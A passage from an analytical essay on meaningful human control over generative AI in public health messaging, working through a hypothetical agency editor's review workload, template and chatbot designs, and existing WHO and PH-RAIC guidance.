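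Cao thinks that the usual tracking condition can miss this problem. It is easy to read it as requiring a system to respond to reasons that a person already has, whereas people often discover what they want to express while they are working. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

- The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The person considers these changes and accepts or rejects them. A feeling that something is wrong can be enough, even if the person cannot yet explain it.
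- A change in the person's reasons makes a difference to how the work develops.
- The person can reject an output in a way that affects later ones, and can choose a direction that the system did not offer.

Cao also keeps a minimal version of the tracing condition. The requirement that reasons make a difference guards against people who see a lucky result and claim they intended it all along. If the work would have turned out the same without the supposed reason, that reason did not control it.

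Suppose a press officer asks a model for messages saying that the measles vaccine is safe. One draft mentions evening clinics, and she realises that the parents she wants to reach mostly miss appointments because of work. She drops the safety theme, asks for messages about opening hours, and rejects drafts that don't fit the new purpose. Her prompting and selecting meet Cao's conditions. A colleague who clicks more often, generating sixty messages about safety and keeping the one that sounds best, may meet none of them.

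Cao's conditions seem right for authorship, but they are neither sufficient nor necessary for the control that a health agency needs. The press officer's reasons could shape her whole message, and it could still give parents the wrong interval between doses. Another employee could copy a paragraph that the agency's doctors approved last year. He would not be its author, but the text would be accurate and the doctors could answer for it. Cao does not claim that the conditions establish this kind of control, and says that control in creative work serves authorship, not safety or accountability.

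An agency even has some reason to resist the first condition, since a press officer should not let a surprising draft change the recommended age for a vaccine the way a novelist can let one change the aim of a book. Cao's last condition is more useful to an agency. If an editor deletes a false claim about side effects on Monday and it returns in Tuesday's drafts, she is correcting texts without controlling the process that produces them. Her correction should also change the sources or the prompt.

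### An invented agency with one editor

In this hypothetical example, a health agency uses a language model to generate 400 vaccination messages a week for different neighbourhoods and age groups. Each message has 5,000 readers. One editor, Elena, has ten hours a week to check the messages, or 1.5 minutes for each.

Suppose 3% of the messages, or 12 a week, contain a serious error, such as a missing warning for people with weak immune systems. Elena catches half of them, so the agency publishes six. Each has 5,000 readers, which makes 30,000 exposures to a serious error every week. The number of people exposed may be lower, because some will read more than one of these messages.

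Without Elena there would be 60,000 exposures, so her work is valuable as long as she rarely damages a sound message. If she introduced a serious error into 1.5% of the other 388 messages, perhaps by cutting a warning to save space, she would cancel almost all the benefit. She can read a short message in 90 seconds, but that leaves her almost no time to look up its claims or ask a doctor.

The agency could instead have the model draft 40 templates and give Elena 15 minutes for each. This takes the same ten hours. Software then makes ten messages from each template by filling in the clinic, date and opening hours from a checked list, so the agency still sends 400.

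Checking fewer texts does not by itself reduce the number of exposures. If 3% of the templates contain a serious error, Elena has an average of 1.2 faulty templates to catch. If she still catches only half, 0.6 get through. Each template reaches 50,000 readers, so the average is again 30,000 exposures. The templates are safer only if she catches a larger share of errors in 15 minutes than in 1.5. If she catches 90%, the average falls to 6,000.

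About eight in nine batches of templates would contain no serious error after Elena's check, but a faulty template would reach 50,000 readers a week until somebody noticed. A correct template needs no new check until the facts change, so Elena can use the time saved to look again at old ones.

Nobody has time to check a live chatbot's replies before parents see them. Suppose it holds 20,000 conversations a week, and 3% include a serious error. That is 600 exposures, which looks low only because the chatbot has a hundredth of the messages' audience; with the same audience, there would be 60,000. At four minutes each, Elena can read 150 conversations a week, less than 1% of the total. This would give her a rough idea of how often the chatbot makes errors, but only after parents had received the advice.

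### Where the criteria disagree

Elena's agency can judge these designs against the tracking and tracing conditions, the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from them, and Shneiderman's two dimensions.

| Criterion | 400 messages | 40 templates | Live chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Weak, because half of the serious errors survive | Good for general facts, poor for unusual circumstances | Good at responding to a parent's worry, uncertain on the facts |
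| Tracing | Met if a manager understands the risks of the workload and accepts responsibility | Met if the person who approves the templates understands their use and answers for it | Met if someone understands the current version's limits and answers for it |
| Moral operational design domain | Easy to write down, but only Elena enforces it | Largely built into the fixed wording | Hard to enforce, because parents can ask anything |
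| Compatible representations | Elena may wrongly assume that drafts follow the official schedule | Staff can see what the software will send | Parents may think that a nurse has checked the reply |
| Ability, authority and responsibility | Fails, because Elena answers for more than she can check | Met if she can consult a doctor | Fails if she answers for every reply |
| Links to responsible people | The log names Elena, but should also name whoever set her workload | Easy to record for each template | Need a record of each reply, the version and who approved it |
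| Two dimensions | High automation, with control that looks high and is low in practice | Moderately high automation and high control | High automation, with little control for the agency over each reply |

The agency's control over the 400 messages can satisfy tracing but fail tracking. A manager may know how often the model is wrong, still assign Elena that workload, and accept the blame for six faulty messages a week. The public would know whom to hold responsible but would still receive the faulty messages. If the manager instead let Elena take the blame, she would be in a moral crumple zone.

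The other two designs also have mixed results on tracking. A parent whose child has a severe allergy has a good reason to want different advice, and a chatbot can respond to that reason while a template gives everyone the same text. But the template can tell parents of children with allergies to phone a nurse, which handles the exception safely without requiring the system to assess it. That makes the template the better choice when a wrong answer could do serious harm, although a chatbot may be better for simple questions that a leaflet does not cover.

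On Shneiderman's diagram, the 400 messages could look best of all, because the model does most of the work and Elena may change every word. But the diagram doesn't separately show how much time she has. The chatbot is also hard to place. A parent has real control, because they can rephrase a question, change the subject or leave, but neither the parent nor Elena can make sure that the next answer is correct.

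### Repairing each design

The agency can fix the first design by sending fewer messages or hiring more editors. Checking 400 messages for 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, or ten people working Elena's hours. It could also sort messages by what they claim, so that medical checks go to new statements about side effects rather than changes in clinic hours. Either way, Elena needs the authority to leave unchecked messages unpublished, so that the number of messages doesn't determine how carefully she reads.

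The main risk with the templates is that they go out of date. Each should have an owner and an expiry date, and a change to the vaccination schedule should suspend every template that depends on it. Somebody also has to test the filled-in versions, because the software could send pensioners information that is correct only for babies.

The chatbot needs the biggest fix. In *Development of an Equity-Centered Sociotechnical Architecture for Generative AI Integration*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) recommend that public health chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation. With this method, software finds passages in an approved collection, and the model bases its answer on them and cites them. The researchers expect this to cut the risk of invented claims drastically. It would probably help, but the model still writes the answer and could misstate an accurate source or omit a warning it contains.

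A stricter fix would let the chatbot choose only from approved answers and pass other questions to a nurse. The chatbot's answers would again be checked before publication, but it would lose much of the flexibility that made it attractive. An agency might accept that loss, since the chatbots in Sehgal and colleagues' trial persuaded parents no better than official leaflets did. The agency would still have to test each new version before release and be able to switch the chatbot off.

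### What the guidance leaves open

*Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (Zahid, Sharma and Ahmed, 2026) offers guidance for public health agencies and groups what they need into four areas: governance, care of data and infrastructure, public participation, and oversight of a system from before its launch until its retirement.

In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a national institute uses generative AI to draft culturally tailored messages and monitor false health claims online. The institute keeps the final text "under human editorial control". It checks that the training data do not encode harmful stereotypes, considers the environmental impact of generating so much text, and writes messages with community organisations. It also sets up ways to quickly find and correct the AI's false statements.

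These aims are sensible, and they cover the stages of purpose, sources, editing and withdrawal. But the evidence for the framework is thin. Nine experts rated its contents as relevant, which does not show that it reduces errors, and Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it in a working agency.

Elena's agency could follow the scenario and still publish six faulty messages a week. A person reviews every message, but Zahid and colleagues do not specify how long that review should take, how many messages one editor can handle or what share of errors is acceptable. Their suggested indicators include a review of every operational system before launch and a performance check every three months. They also suggest an average of under 72 hours between detecting an incident in a safety-critical system and documenting a response. That period begins only when somebody notices the error,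 and the documented response need not be a correction that readers see. They want agencies to set their own thresholds, but an agency that follows their examples may not think to set one for an editor's workload.

They also leave some doubt about chatbots. In the scenario, a person reviews every output before publication, which is impossible in a live conversation. In a separate list of examples, they ask for human oversight of a chatbot's high-risk advice, monitoring for invented claims, and clear ways to pass a problem to a person. An agency would have to decide for itself which questions are high-risk and how the chatbot should recognise them.

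The World Health Organization (WHO) has spread its guidance over several documents, including one published in 2024 on large multi-modal models, which can work with images and sound as well as text. HIFA's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024) reproduces the announcement, which mentions more than 40 recommendations for governments and technology companies, among others. The five uses the guidance describes, according to HealthITAnalytics' *WHO Releases Governance Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, are clinical care, use by patients, clerical work, medical education and research, a list that does not include public health campaigns.

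The WHO's rules for its own staff are closer to Elena's work. *Responsible AI @ WHO* (Pujari, 2026) announced a second version of them in January 2026, citing the risks of staff using unvetted AI tools. One list of examples on the same staff portal lets staff use AI to draft public web articles from verified WHO data, but forbids content without proper attribution or verification (Pujari, 2026). Another lets them use AI to design campaigns but not to target people without their consent, and requires outside firms to disclose any use of AI in a WHO campaign (Pujari, 2026).

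The WHO also allows virtual assistants such as its own S.A.R.A.H. to give health information to the public, but not medical advice unless health professionals have properly verified it. The two are hard to separate in a conversation. For example, a parent who asks whether a child with a fever can have a vaccine today wants both information and advice.

Most of these examples don't specify who should check a text or how. Pujari (2026), in *Internal facing*, rules out relying "solely" on AI-generated content for documents such as briefing notes. The word "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in data protection law, because even 90 seconds of Elena's time is some oversight. The rule on translation is clearer about who is responsible, since the WHO's language team must review and approve AI translations of official communications and publications. According to Health Tech World's *WHO paper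 sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*, a WHO paper from June 2026 also recommends points at which a person must approve AI-supported work, and panels that combine expertise in the subject, research methods and ethics. None of these rules or recommendations, as described, sets a minimum time for checking a message.

### Urgent messages in an outbreak

Health officials may reply that they do not have time for such careful checks while a disease is spreading. Speed is one of the main attractions of generative AI in an emergency. A WHO newsletter, reproduced in HIFA's *WHO EPI-WIN*, mentions faster work and extra capacity in acute emergencies. For *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) surveyed scholars and professionals about communication in health emergencies. Of the 34 who completed the final round, 44% ranked generating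 and distributing content among AI's three best uses.

A full review takes 15 minutes per message, and would take 100 hours only if the agency wanted to check 400. Measles symptoms usually take more than a week to appear, so a 15-minute delay will rarely matter in an outbreak, and Elena can check the most urgent message first. If she catches 90% of serious errors, that check spares an average of 135 readers from seeing one (3% × 90% × 5,000). The agency should skip the check only if a 15-minute delay would do more harm than the check prevents.

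Sometimes a health agency has to send a message at once. Suppose a clinic discovers at nine in the morning that its vaccines have been stored too warm, and parents are already on their way. A template that needs only the clinic's name lets the agency send a cancellation immediately and safely.

A health agency could prepare its most important messages before an outbreak, through expert consultation that would take too long during one. For the study *Developing public health risk messages about antibiotic resistance using metaphors*, for example, researchers consulted a panel of 37 communication experts working in 27 countries over three rounds.

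Templates are least useful when the facts are new, because nobody can approve a sentence in advance about a virus that nobody has studied. A model is also more likely to be wrong about a new virus, as GPT-3 was about COVID-19, so the agency can most need to check messages when it most needs to send them quickly. It can publish less, stating only what it has confirmed and what it does not yet know, and have a second qualified person available to approve messages. If a manager orders a message out before anyone has checked it, the manager should record the decision, arrange a check within hours and take responsibility for the result.

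Zahid and colleagues suggest a similar compromise, consulting the public quickly on urgent decisions and at greater length on lasting systems. Some of Mahl and colleagues' experts also feared that AI would fail during a crisis after agencies had come to depend on it. Elena and her colleagues therefore need to stay practiced enough to write an urgent message themselves.

### What readers should control

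Readers bear the harm from a bad message but have none of Elena's powers. They could at least have the means to question a message. In *Beyond explainability*, Sona, Sanjith and colleagues (2026) argue that communities have a right to know when AI helps to make decisions that affect their health. In *The generative illusion*, Joseph, Jose and Jose (2025) want AI tools to carry something like a nutrition label that lists accuracy rates, known biases and version history. They also want AI health information to include citations.

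Elena's readers would learn from a label with an accuracy rate that about 1.5% of the published messages contain a serious error, but not whether theirs is one of them. A citation is more useful to the few readers who check it, but neither the label nor the citation can replace the agency's own check.

Readers who notice an error also need somewhere to report it. If one in a thousand of the agency's 30,000 weekly exposures leads to a report, the agency will receive 30 reports each week. If Elena had to answer them at five minutes each, she would spend two and a half hours on them and have just over a minute left for each new message. The agency would need someone else to handle complaints, and that person would need the authority to suspend a message while a doctor looks at it.

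A correction should reach the people who saw the mistake. If a note on the agency's website reaches only 10% of them, 27,000 of the 30,000 exposures remain uncorrected. Sending the correction to everyone on the original mailing list would work much better. This is harder with a chatbot, because the agency needs users' contact details, and people may ask about embarrassing subjects only if they can stay anonymous. Parents could choose to leave only a phone number for corrections.

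Community review can catch problems earlier, especially those an editor is likely to miss. People from the intended audience can tell the agency that a message sounds patronising or assumes everyone has a car. As with the Australian vaping adverts, someone else should check the medical claims, but a community panel could have the power to send back an unsuitable message.

The panel also needs evidence that its advice had some effect. Zahid and colleagues suggest documenting consultation for at least 60% of the tools that affect a whole population, but an agency could meet that target by holding meetings and changing nothing. It should publish what the panel asked for and what the agency did in response.

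A panel could read 40 templates over a few evenings, but not 400 new messages every week. For a chatbot, panel members could write the test questions, because they know what people in their position are likely to ask, as did the user who exposed Tessa's diet advice.
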